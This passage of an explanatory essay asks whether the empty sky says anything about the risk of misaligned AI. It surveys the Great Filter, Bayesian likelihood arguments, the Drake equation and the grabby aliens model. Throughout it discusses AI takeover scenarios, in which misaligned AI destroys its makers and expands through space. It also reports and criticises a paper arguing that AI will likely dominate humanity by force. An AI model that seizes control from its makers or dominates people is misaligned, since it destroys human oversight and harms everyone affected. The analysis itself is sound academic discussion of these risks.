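# The Fermi paradox as evidence about misaligned AI expansion

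## The empty sky and the argument about AI

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the great number and age of the stars and the absence of any sign of other civilizations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who by most accounts asked colleagues over lunch in 1950, "Where is everybody?" The Milky Way holds a few hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. If even a tiny share of them had produced technological species, some of those species would have had ample time to reach Earth or to alter their surroundings in ways that astronomers could detect.

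Since about 2010, a handful of writers have treated this silence as evidence about artificial intelligence. Many researchers fear that a sufficiently advanced AI could take control from its makers and pursue goals they would reject. Such an AI is usually called misaligned, and the outcome these researchers fear, the permanent loss of humanity's future, is called doom. If civilizations regularly lost control in this way, the argument goes, some of the resulting AIs should have spread across space by now, and we should either see them or not exist. Since we exist and see no such AIs, the danger may be smaller than it looks.

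### The Great Filter

The argument grew out of an older one. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Great Filter* (1998), listed nine steps between dead matter and a civilization that spreads visibly through space: the right kind of star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and a colonization explosion. Biologists have plausible accounts of the early steps, and technological optimists have one of the last. Yet life seems not to have completed all nine steps around any of a billion trillion stars, so at least one step must be far harder than these accounts suggest. Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes completing all the steps so rare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Where are they?* (2008), describes it as a "probability barrier".

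Our prospects depend on where the barrier lies. An early filter, one that lies before humanity's present stage, would mean that we have already had our improbable luck and may face no comparable barrier ahead, while a late filter would mean that something stops nearly every civilization that gets as far as we have. Hanson therefore counts the discovery of independent life elsewhere as probably bad news, because each early step that turns out to be easy leaves more of the difficulty for later.

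In *Beware future filters* (2010), Hanson starts from more than 10^20 stars, none of which has given rise to a visible interstellar civilization. The filter must therefore cut the odds by a factor of at least 10^20. If only a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, still lies ahead of us, that is a factor of 10^2, and our chance of ever starting a wave of colonization is below one percent.

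### Why a powerful AI would spread

Expanding into space would help an AI pursue almost any goal. An AI that wants to prove theorems can use more computers, and one that wants to preserve a single object forever can use more defences and more distance between its backups. Both need matter and energy, nearly all of which is far from where the AI starts. Writers on AI safety use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps. In 1998, Hanson had made much the same point about living societies. He wrote that even a population of virtual-reality addicts would want more mass and energy to run better computers, and would want to spread out so that no local disaster could destroy it.

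Hanson expected expansion mainly because of competition, but that reason applies less well to AI. When many groups vary and compete, those that spread eventually outnumber those that stay. A single AI in full control of its home system has no rivals there, and Hanson conceded that his evolutionary model need not apply to descendants who have stopped competing among themselves. The only remaining reason to expect such an AI to expand is that resources are useful. A commenter on a 2012 LessWrong post pointed out that even this reason might not hold, because an AI that had rewired itself to feel permanently satisfied might never need anything beyond its own solar system.

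A more recent dispute is also about motives. Popov argued in 2026 that AI would act as a "rationality filter", since much of the human urge to conquer space comes from a desire for prestige that a machine would not share. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts this point about prestige but argues that an AI could have other reasons to send out probes, such as preserving knowledge, reducing risks to its own survival or watching rare biospheres. This expansion might be quiet, however, so we could miss it.

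In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), the astronomer Michael Hart estimated how long a species would take to spread across the galaxy if it sent expeditions to the hundred nearest stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each colony later sent out its own. Without pauses between voyages, the species would reach most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waited as long as a typical voyage before sending ships, the time would roughly double. Both times are short compared with the galaxy's age of about ten billion years. The fuel requirement also seemed manageable. Hart estimated that a fusion-powered ship would set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, enough to speed up and slow down again.

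Hart also pointed out that an explanation based on alien preferences has to hold for every species at every time. If the inhabitants of one planet preferred contemplation to travel, that would explain why they stayed at home in one millennium, but they might change their minds in the next, and their neighbours might never have shared the preference. Any theory on which AIs choose to stay at home has to meet the same requirement.

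Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the calculation from stars to galaxies in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). In their plan, automated factories first mine the planet Mercury and turn the material into a Dyson swarm, a set of mirrors that orbit the Sun and collect its light. Energy from the first mirrors powers the mining for the next ones, so the work grows exponentially, and on their assumptions Mercury is gone in 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire small probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and whatever else it needs. Most of the launch mass is rocket fuel for braking on arrival.

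| Launch speed and braking rocket | Mass of a probe at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time at full power to launch to all of them | Galaxies that could have reached us, starting 2 billion years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed, fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 2.6 million |
| 80% of light speed, fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 9.6 million |
| 99% of light speed, antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 16.7 million |

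The paper takes its title from the slowest of the three launches, which would use six hours of the Sun's energy. The last column matters most for the paradox, because if humans could make these launches, so could others, and they may have had a long head start. The paradox then covers our own galaxy and the millions of others from which somebody could already have arrived.

Nobody has built a replicator of this sort, and Armstrong and Sandberg describe their method as exploratory engineering, meaning they ask what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They say the efficiency of the fission rocket is perhaps the weakest of their supposedly conservative assumptions. But the margins are so wide that the details hardly matter. Even with a replicator more than ten million times heavier, at 500 tonnes, the launches would take roughly 900 to 11,400 years of the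 swarm's output, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale.

Filling much of the universe would also take very few launches. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping built a deliberately simple model with three parameters: how often a galaxy spontaneously gives rise to a self-spreading technology, how fast the technology travels, and how early in cosmic history the first one can appear. He uses them to compute X, the average number of expansion fronts that should have reached a typical galaxy by now. The share of galaxies still untouched is then e^(−X). If fronts move at a tenth of the speed of light and the first launch is possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies is enough to have filled half the universe by today. If they move close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough. Because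 the untouched share falls exponentially, ten times as many launches would raise the filled share from half to 99.9 percent.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that settlement would spread slowly, by diffusion, and Geoffrey Landis showed in 1998 that a spreading process in which some colonies stop can leave large empty regions behind. Kipping answers that each of these proposals adds an assumption to the model, and that some of them fit biological settlers, who want pleasant worlds, better than they fit machines. His reply is therefore stronger if the expanding party is an AI.

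### From the filter to unfriendly AI

Katja Grace argued in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010) that runaway AI cannot account for any part of the Great Filter. For the twelve years between Hanson's essay and hers, people who worried about a late filter could count runaway AI as a candidate. Grace ruled out some existential risks because they would destroy the whole observable universe, so if one had already happened elsewhere, we would not exist. Others are "not the end", because they ruin what a species values but still allow expansion into space. Superintelligent AI belongs in the second group, since it would presumably be better at colonizing than its makers.

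Hanson credited the point to Grace in *Beware future filters*, published the same month, November 2010. He wrote that a powerful unfriendly AI that left a visible mark on the universe could not be part of a future filter, because "we'd see the paperclips out there". The paperclips refer to a stock example in which an AI given the goal of making paperclips turns everything within reach into them. After ruling out such an AI, Hanson considered the remaining risks: slow-spreading nanotechnology, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian state that ends growth, and hostile aliens. None seemed likely enough to him, so he concluded that most of the filter probably lies in our past, perhaps at the origin of life. He still recommended building more refuges.

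The idea reached a wider audience through a parenthetical remark in another of Hanson's posts. He urged readers to take seriously the chance of a disaster ahead, and added that it could not be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis expanded on this remark in a post on the forum LessWrong, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), where UFAI stands for unfriendly AI. Lewis argued that if the filter still lay ahead and AI were a major part of it, we should expect to see other civilizations' AIs spreading across the universe, or to have already been wiped out by them. A commenter from the Singularity Institute, then the main organization working on the danger from AI, replied that its staff had always held that unfriendly AI makes the puzzle worse instead of explaining it.

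### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the reasoning uses five claims.

1. Many civilizations in our past light cone (all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now) developed advanced AI.
2. Advanced AI usually turns out misaligned.
3. Misaligned AI usually expands through space.
4. If such an AI had expanded in our past light cone, we would see it, or it would already have overrun us.
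5. We see no such thing, and nothing has overrun us.

These claims cannot all be true. If there were many civilizations, most of them built misaligned AI, and most of those AIs expanded, then we should have noticed at least one of them or been destroyed.

"Usually" can also be read as a statement about probability, which makes the conflict a matter of degree. Suppose, for illustration, that an advanced AI has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, that a misaligned one has a 50 percent chance of expanding, and that we would have a 50 percent chance of noticing the expansion or falling victim to it. Each civilization that builds advanced AI then has a one in eight chance of causing an expansion that we notice or fall victim to. With 20 such civilizations, acting independently, the chance of an empty sky is about 7 percent. With 100, it is less than one in 500,000. In the appendix to his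 1998 essay, Hanson similarly concluded that the expected number of expansions reaching us by now cannot be much more than one.

So at least one premise must be false, but logic alone does not show which. Perhaps few civilizations ever reached advanced AI (against premise 1), because life is rare or some other disaster strikes first. In either case, building an AI that stays under control could still be as hard as the pessimists believe. Perhaps misaligned AIs destroy their makers but stay at home (against premise 3). Perhaps an expansion close to the speed of light gives almost no warning before it arrives (against premise 4). The observation itself (premise 5) may even be wrong, if aliens are here and hiding, though Hart did not argue against this because he thought so few astronomers believed it.

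The remaining option is to reject premise 2, the claim that advanced AI is usually misaligned. Of the five options, this is the only one that is good news about AI itself. But it may not explain the empty sky, since civilizations that kept control of their AI might have expanded just as visibly.

### Three conclusions that need separating

Readers of these posts have drawn three different conclusions: AI is not the Great Filter, a late filter is hard to reconcile with expanding misaligned AI, and our own risk of doom is lower than we thought. People often treat these as one claim, but some are much better supported than others.

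If misaligned AI expands and we would notice it, then AI does not explain the silence and is not the Great Filter. An AI that destroys its makers and then fills their galaxy has itself passed through the filter. Grace and Hanson were right about this, provided that the AI does expand. The astronomer Michael Garrett takes the opposite view in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024), suggesting that AI may end civilizations before they settle a second planet. For his proposal to explain the whole silence, AI would have to destroy its makers and then collapse or stay put in practically every case, so the proposal has difficulty passing Hart's test. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues similarly that once a civilization has AI and industry that runs itself, it becomes difficult to say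 why nothing at all would leave.

*SIA says AI is no big threat*, a companion to Grace's post on filters, had already pointed out that a big AI explosion in our future requires the filter ahead of us to be tiny. Lewis, who referred readers to Grace's earlier discussion, argued that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should fear an expanding AI, because the many civilizations that reached our stage evidently did not produce one. Someone convinced that such an AI is the main danger should conclude that the filter lies behind us, since otherwise other civilizations' AIs would be everywhere. A commenter added that anyone who insists on a late filter must believe we face some unidentified risk that is much more likely than an uncontrolled AI.

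James Miller of Smith College turned the tension into a formal argument in *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018). His Bayesian models describe people who have evidence for both dangers but know that at most one can be real. He finds that humanity should possibly be more optimistic if it has convincing evidence for both than if it has convincing evidence for just one.

A simple case shows how this counterintuitive result can arise. Suppose three situations are equally likely: we are safe, we face a late filter, or we face an expanding AI. Our method of spotting dangers is either perfectly sound or so alarmist that it always raises every alarm. If it raises only the late-filter alarm, the method must be sound, so the filter is real and our chance of safety is zero. If it raises both alarms, it must be alarmist, because the two dangers cannot both be real, and our chance of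 safety returns to one in three.

Miller is right to say "possibly," because the result depends on how the warnings go wrong. A second warning is reassuring only if getting both casts doubt on the warning system. Suppose instead that, in the same three situations, each warning errs independently, sounding 90 percent of the time when its danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it is not. A warning of the late filter alone then leaves about a 10 percent chance of safety, and both warnings together leave about 5 percent.

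The belief that our own risk of doom is lower than we thought has the least support. Grace argued for a version of it in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If we will one day build an AI that remakes the reachable universe, then we are the first civilization in roughly our past light cone to get this far, and the entire filter is behind us. But learning that the filter is enormous should make us expect larger obstacles ahead of us as well as behind us, and a large obstacle ahead would probably stop us before we built such an AI. This makes such an AI less likely. Grace thinks the effect is much stronger under the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence.

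Even if one accepts all this, much of the probability taken away from AI goes to whatever else might stop us, not to survival. In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, Grace wrote that AI becomes less of a concern relative to other existential risks, and Lewis likewise wrote about the proportion of the total risk that we should attribute to AI. That proportion can fall while the danger from AI stays the same. If someone puts the chance of ruin at 10 percent from AI and 10 percent from everything else, then raises the second figure to 30 percent because of the empty sky, AI's share of the risk falls from a half to a quarter, but the chance of ruin from AI is still 10 percent.

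Lewis himself gave the clearest reason for caution. He allowed that a given planet might have a one in a googol chance of producing intelligent life (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), and that intelligent life might have a one in ten chance of getting safely through the arrival of superhuman AI. With those odds, we would almost certainly be alone in the visible universe and see exactly the sky we see now, and we would face a 90 percent chance of disaster. We would see the same sky if the chance of getting through safely were nine in ten.

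## Would aligned civilizations look any different?

A civilization that kept control of its AI would have much the same use for the stars as an escaped AI, because longer lives, more descendants and more knowledge also take matter and energy. It would also have a defensive motive to expand, since another civilization's runaway AI could not easily take star systems the civilization already held. So an empty sky is evidence against both expanding aligned civilizations and expanding misaligned AI.

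Spreading to other stars need not be a large project, either. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply within hours. In 10,000 years, a civilization launching one probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. Even a cautious society that wanted only a backup of its knowledge and living species could manage that.

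Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who has long argued that misaligned AI will probably kill everyone, also makes this reply. In a Twitter post, he called the Fermi paradox "orthogonal to AI issues". He wrote that the puzzle is the same whether evolved creatures or superintelligences are consuming the stars, because either can build fast probes.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that the lack of visible alien AIs is reassuring. It reasons that whatever can happen here has probably happened in countless other places, and that a runaway AI would keep growing until astronomers could see it. Since they see nothing, some limit must stop growth first. One reader replied that the same facts support an alarming argument just as well, in which surely some civilizations wanted to expand, but none got here, so something destroys civilizations, and it may be AI. The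 reader rejected both arguments, saying that the alarming one ignores the absence of AIs and the reassuring one ignores the absence of civilizations that survived AI.

### The likelihood calculation

A short formula makes the dispute precise. Let N be the number of civilizations in our past light cone that built advanced AI, and d the chance that such an AI turns out misaligned. Let m be the chance that a misaligned AI expands in a way that we would have noticed or not survived, and a the same chance for an aligned civilization. If the civilizations are independent, the probability of silence is

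(1 − dm − (1 − d)a)^N.

If m equals a, the expression reduces to (1 − a)^N and d drops out. Silence is then equally probable whether nearly every civilization loses control of AI or nearly every one keeps it.

Now suppose that m and a differ, at 0.9 and 0.5, and that there were ten civilizations. If d is 0.1, each civilization leaves the sky empty with probability 0.46, and all ten do so with probability 4 × 10⁻⁴. If d is 0.9, these probabilities are 0.14 and 3 × 10⁻⁹. The likelihood ratio is about 147,000 to one in favour of the lower d. Anyone who began with even odds between the two values of d would become practically certain that alignment usually works.

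But both probabilities are tiny. When an observation is that unlikely under every hypothesis, an assumption they share is probably wrong, and the obvious candidate here is N = 10. If we allow an even chance that N was zero, silence has a probability of 0.5002 if d is 0.1 and 0.5000 if d is 0.9. The likelihood ratio then drops to about 1.0004, and a 50 percent belief in the higher d falls to 49.99 percent.

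Whatever the values of m and a, we can learn much about AI from the silence only if we were almost certain, before looking, that others existed. If q is the prior probability that nobody was there, the probability of silence is between q and 1 on any view of AI. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/q, which is 2 when q is one half. In the example above, the ratio is still only 1.04 when q is 1 percent, and reaches about 420 when q is one in a million.

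### How likely is it that nobody was there?

There is independent support for assuming something close to even odds on an empty universe. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces the puzzle to the way people use the Drake equation. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises and the average lifetime of a detectable civilization. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew it exactly.

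A toy example in the paper shows how much this matters. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it is empty is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the factors are instead drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but most of that average comes from relatively crowded galaxies.

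Sandberg and colleagues first recombined published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation at random. This gave a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They then set their own ranges. The widest by far is for the origin of life, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how improbable the necessary chemistry is. With these ranges, the mean number of civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone rises to 52 percent for the galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other factor, uncertainty about the origin of life leaves a 32 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

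These figures are what one should expect before looking for other civilizations. Taking the silence into account raises them to 53 to 99.6 percent for the galaxy and 39 to 85 percent for the observable universe, depending on which evidence one counts. Failed searches for signals from nearby stars add only a few percentage points, far less than the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy.

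Sandberg and colleagues estimate how many civilizations are detectable at one time, whereas N in the likelihood calculation includes every civilization that ever built advanced AI. If civilizations are short-lived, N could be a hundred million times larger than their number. This difference probably matters little, because they found that making the origin of life ten billion times easier hardly changed their results, since the range of possibilities extends so much further down.

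The paper also calculates which estimates the silence should change most. Depending on the evidence, the silence lowers the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers the median lifetime of civilizations by at most a factor of about two. The fraction could lie anywhere within a hundred orders of magnitude, so a drop of twenty orders is plausible, whereas the lifetime ranges over only about eight. Misalignment can account for even less of the silence. With m at 0.9 and a at 0.5, cutting d from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the share of civilizations that expand visibly from 86 to 54 percent, which is less than a factor of two.

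This also answers the possible objection that the likelihood calculation allowed only for ten civilizations or none. With exactly one other civilization, silence would favour the lower d by a ratio of 3.3. But if we know so little that the expected number could equally well have any order of magnitude from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10¹⁰, the ratio is only about 1.005, because very little of that range lies near one.

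Sandberg and colleagues note that the result would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation, also counts against extremely rare life. Sandberg stresses in a popular account of the paper that an early filter does not guarantee our survival.

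### When species differ

So far we have assumed that every species has the same d. If each species draws its own value independently, the formula still holds with the average in place of d, but silence is then evidence about the average for other species and little evidence about our own prospects. Some obstacles to alignment, such as the difficulty of specifying a goal precisely, may be common to all species, while others may depend on biology and politics. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (Raiden, 2016), James Miller imagined a planet under a single absolute ruler with a thousand-year lifespan, who could block research into any technology. Humanity cannot count on that kind of coordination.

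Even modest doubt about whether other civilizations resemble ours greatly weakens the evidence about our own d. In the earlier case where ten civilizations certainly existed, suppose there is an even chance that they share our d, and that otherwise their d is independent of ours and equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The likelihood ratio for our d then falls from 147,000 to 3, because a pessimist about humanity can always suppose that the others were better placed.

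Other civilizations may also never have tried to build a friendly AI. Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, argued that if many civilizations had tried and lost control of the AI, we might see traces, so the lack of traces is evidence that this did not happen repeatedly. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes their own counterargument that earlier civilizations may have held back because they discovered that such an AI was too difficult or too dangerous to build. In that case, the same lack of traces would be closer to a warning than a reassurance.

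### Reasons for aligned civilizations to hold back

The argument from silence works only if misaligned AIs are much more likely than aligned civilizations to expand visibly, and there is a reasonable case that they are. Evolution and social life can produce values such as restraint, respect for other people's territory and a wish to leave wilderness alone. Humans set aside nature reserves, and an AI that served similar creatures might do so on a larger scale. There is no particular reason to expect such limits in a goal that arises by accident in a badly designed AI.

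Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers an extreme case of this contrast. He argues that even if most advanced species were "monks" who had given up worldly gain, a carelessly designed superintelligence would still tend to seize resources. Such accidents could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. In this case, a is close to zero and m is high, so seeing no accidents would be real evidence that they are rare.

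Diminishing returns might have a similar effect. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, cites findings that human well-being rises only with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. He suggests that old societies and their AIs would therefore have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies. This seems more plausible for creatures who want to live well than for an AI that maximizes paperclips and values the trillionth as much as the first. But the argument is incomplete even for those creatures, because a second galaxy could hold as many new people as the first. That would matter to a society that values additional lives, even if the galaxy did little for people who already had one.

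Restraint also has to be very broad to keep a civilization out of sight. An AI ordered to leave living worlds alone could still use dead planets, asteroids and stars, which probably make up nearly everything there is. Its probes would obey the same physics as any other civilization's. Because *a* is the chance that anyone in the civilization expands, one group that leaves is enough to make a society visible, even if millions of others are content to stay home.

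Other proposed limits apply to both kinds of civilization. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that exponential growth cannot last on a planet, in a solar system or across a galaxy, so a civilization must either slow down or collapse. If they are right, m and a fall together, and d still makes no difference.

The table compares several combinations, with ten civilizations in each. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the lower risk of misalignment.

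| Misaligned AI expands visibly (m) | Aligned civilization expands visibly (a) | Probability of silence if d = 0.1 | Probability of silence if d = 0.9 | Likelihood ratio if all ten certainly existed | Likelihood ratio with an even chance of nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 147,000 | 1.0004 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 million | 1.35 |
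| 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1/147,000 | 0.9996 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.35 | 1/6 million | 0.74 |

The third row, roughly Olson's universe of monks, is the best case for the reassuring argument. It would lower a 50 percent belief in the higher d to about 43 percent. But this result depends on there being few civilizations. With a hundred instead of ten, accidents would be nearly certain even at the lower d, and the ratio in the last column would fall back to about 1.00003.

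### Misaligned AI that stays at home

The argument reverses in the last two rows of the table, where misaligned AI is less likely than an aligned civilization to expand. In that case, seeing no sign of alien expansion is evidence that AI usually ends up misaligned.

Such an AI might stay home because its goal concerns a single planet. It might also see every colony as a future rival, since messages between stars take years and a distant copy's aims could drift from the original's. The astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio offer a broader reason in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They argue that natural selection favors aggression and expansion in living things but does not act on machines that design their successors. Electronic minds might last a billion years and lead quiet, contemplative lives.

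Craig Walton, an earth scientist, disputes this in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and non-random selection among the variants, and self-copying machines would supply all three. Perfect copying would not prevent evolution, because the machines would have to adapt to local materials, and signals limited to the speed of light would be too slow to keep distant copies identical. Walton accepts that an AI determined to avoid evolution could not expand at all, and this is a coherent motive for staying home. But he finds it contrived to suppose that every AI aggressive enough to wipe out its makers would then lose all interest in expansion.

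Raiden suggested a less contrived possibility, that many AIs may be powerful but unstable, with goals that contradict themselves or stop making sense as the AI learns more about the world. Such an AI could destroy its makers and then itself. The commenter turchin replied that a failing AI might first release simple self-copying probes, or leave survivors who could travel to the stars without it, and that among 100,000 AIs at least one would surely do so. Raiden answered that not every case has to fail, only enough to make our observations unsurprising.

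For there to be an even chance that none of 100,000 civilizations visibly expands, each must have less than about a 7 in a million chance of doing so, whether or not its AI is aligned. If half of aligned civilizations would expand, all but about one civilization in 70,000 must lose control of its AI. Raiden concluded that, if the proposal is right, making AI friendly must be extremely hard.

Garrett's proposal has the same problem, even with his own numbers. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, he argues that AI improves much faster than spaceflight, so a civilization typically lasts only 100 to 200 years. It might die in a nuclear war escalated by automated weapons or from a virus designed by a superintelligence. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, this lifetime leaves one or two civilizations transmitting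 in the galaxy at any time, which fits the lack of radio signals.

But the same values imply that one new civilization appears every century, or 100 million over ten billion years. For the galaxy to have an even chance of remaining unsettled, each civilization's chance of sending out anything that spreads would have to be less than 7 in a billion. Garrett himself notes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. A short lifetime explains why we hear few transmissions today, but not why no machines from earlier civilizations are here.

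### Reading an AI's motives from the sky

Some recent writers infer how a superintelligence must behave from the lack of visible alien expansion. *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* (2025) notes that humans took only about a century to get from primitive computers to the idea of AI, and finds it implausible that nobody else built a superintelligence in 13.8 billion years. Because we see no galactic-scale expansion, the post concludes that aggressive expansion is a losing strategy. It suggests that expanding AIs may destroy themselves, meet older and stronger AIs, or provoke whoever is running our universe as a simulation. It argues that a rational superintelligence would therefore cooperate and protect humanity, and that designers should build this reasoning into it.

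The century that the post cites covers only the easy part of a civilization's development, after it has primitive computers. How often a planet gets that far is still uncertain. If there was an even chance that nobody else existed, the 1/q limit applies, and silence can at most double the odds that expansion is a losing strategy. Someone who gave that idea a 5 percent chance should raise it to a little under 10 percent at most. Even that would not favour protecting humanity, since an AI that destroyed its makers and stayed at home would leave the sky just as silent.

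*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* (2026) offers two explanations for the silence: either humanity is first, or something stops civilizations like ours from becoming visible. The paper argues that AI is the likely obstacle, because large-scale space industry requires enormous amounts of computation, which would produce advanced AI before such an industry could be built. Since humans would never restrain themselves for long, the AI must be powerful enough to stop them, whether by killing them, persuading them or, most plausibly, using force. The paper concludes that alignment researchers should stop counting on AI that leaves people free to pursue their own ambitions, and instead try to make AI's domination more humane.

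A commenter objected that we see no large AI civilizations either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is a separate question. The author replied that if the makers remain free, we must explain why both they and their AIs stay small, whereas one dominant AI with steady preferences could enforce restraint on everybody. This would explain the silence of one planet, but silence across many planets also requires nearly all dominant AIs to prefer staying small. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of that preference, the probability that a hundred of them would all have it is about 3 in 100,000.

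The post treats "humanity is first" as possible but too narrow to be the default. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 38 percent before taking into account any observations of the sky. With that figure, silence multiplies the odds of universal domination by stay-at-home AIs by at most 2.6. It raises the odds of universal self-destruction, or of any other theory on which nobody ever expands, by the same factor, so the post's preference for coercion over the alternatives rests entirely on guesses about what such an AI would want.

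## Would we see an expanding civilization? The grabby aliens model

An alien AI could hold a large part of the universe today without our knowing, because the light from its territory may not have reached us yet. How likely this is depends on when expanding civilizations start, how fast they spread and what they do to the places they take. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) built a model to estimate the first two. They call a civilization grabby if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the space it holds and keeps new civilizations from arising there, and quiet otherwise. They estimate each of the model's three parameters from data.

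### Hard steps and an early humanity

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that evolution has to pass through several steps in order, and that some of them are hard, meaning that on average they would take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If the average waiting times are a₁, a₂ and so on, the chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is approximately

Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

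The chance that a planet produces a civilization grows as time to the power n, where n is the number of hard steps. The difficulty of the steps affects only the constant that multiplies this. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance, and one that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations before it turns malignant.

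Earth's history gives an estimate of n, the number of hard steps. On the few planets where every step succeeds within the window T, each hard step takes about T/(n + 1) on average, however difficult it was, and so does the time left over at the end. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests about four hard steps, but life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues settle on six, with a plausible range from 3 to 12. The estimate is loose because it comes from two intervals on one planet.

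On these assumptions, humanity appeared surprisingly early. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. If their planets stay habitable for that long, the power law implies that nearly all civilizations should appear on those planets, most of them long after today. Hanson and colleagues combined the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long they last. When they assumed that planets could stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity's date of 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang usually fell within the first 1 percent of civilizations to appear.

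Small, long-lived stars may be bad places for life, since they tend to scorch their planets with flares and lock one side into permanent daylight. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection holds only if advanced life has to follow a path much like Earth's, and that ocean worlds, for example, would escape most of these problems. But the puzzle depends heavily on small stars. If no planet stays habitable for longer than ten billion years, humanity is still within roughly the first tenth of arrivals at n = 6, which is hardly unlikely enough to need explaining.

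### The deadline and the three parameters

Hanson and colleagues explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history by proposing a deadline for new civilizations. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, no others can arise independently after that, no matter how long small stars keep shining. Any civilization that sees an unoccupied sky must therefore have appeared early.

In the model, the chance that a grabby civilization has started in a given region grows as tⁿ, where t is the time since the Big Bang and the number of hard steps sets n. Each civilization then spreads in all directions at the same constant speed until it meets another. We can estimate how often they start from our own date, because if humanity might soon become grabby, today is roughly a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations start. This holds even if our descendants choose not to expand.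 We can estimate the third parameter, the expansion speed, from what we see in the sky. Slow expanders would be visible for a very long time before they reached us, and their territories would typically look much larger than the full moon. Since we see none, speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit badly, and the estimate is over half the speed of light.

With these values, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Grabby Aliens (2021), the project's website, gives a birth rate of about one grabby civilization per million galaxies.

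The website also includes the claim that aliens are real, which is stronger than the argument supports. The model uses the empty sky to set the expansion speed and the date we appeared to set the birth rate, so neither observation can confirm the model. The remaining evidence that grabby civilizations exist is how early we appeared, and it is only as strong as the case for hard steps and for habitable planets around small stars.

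### Who gets to see an empty sky

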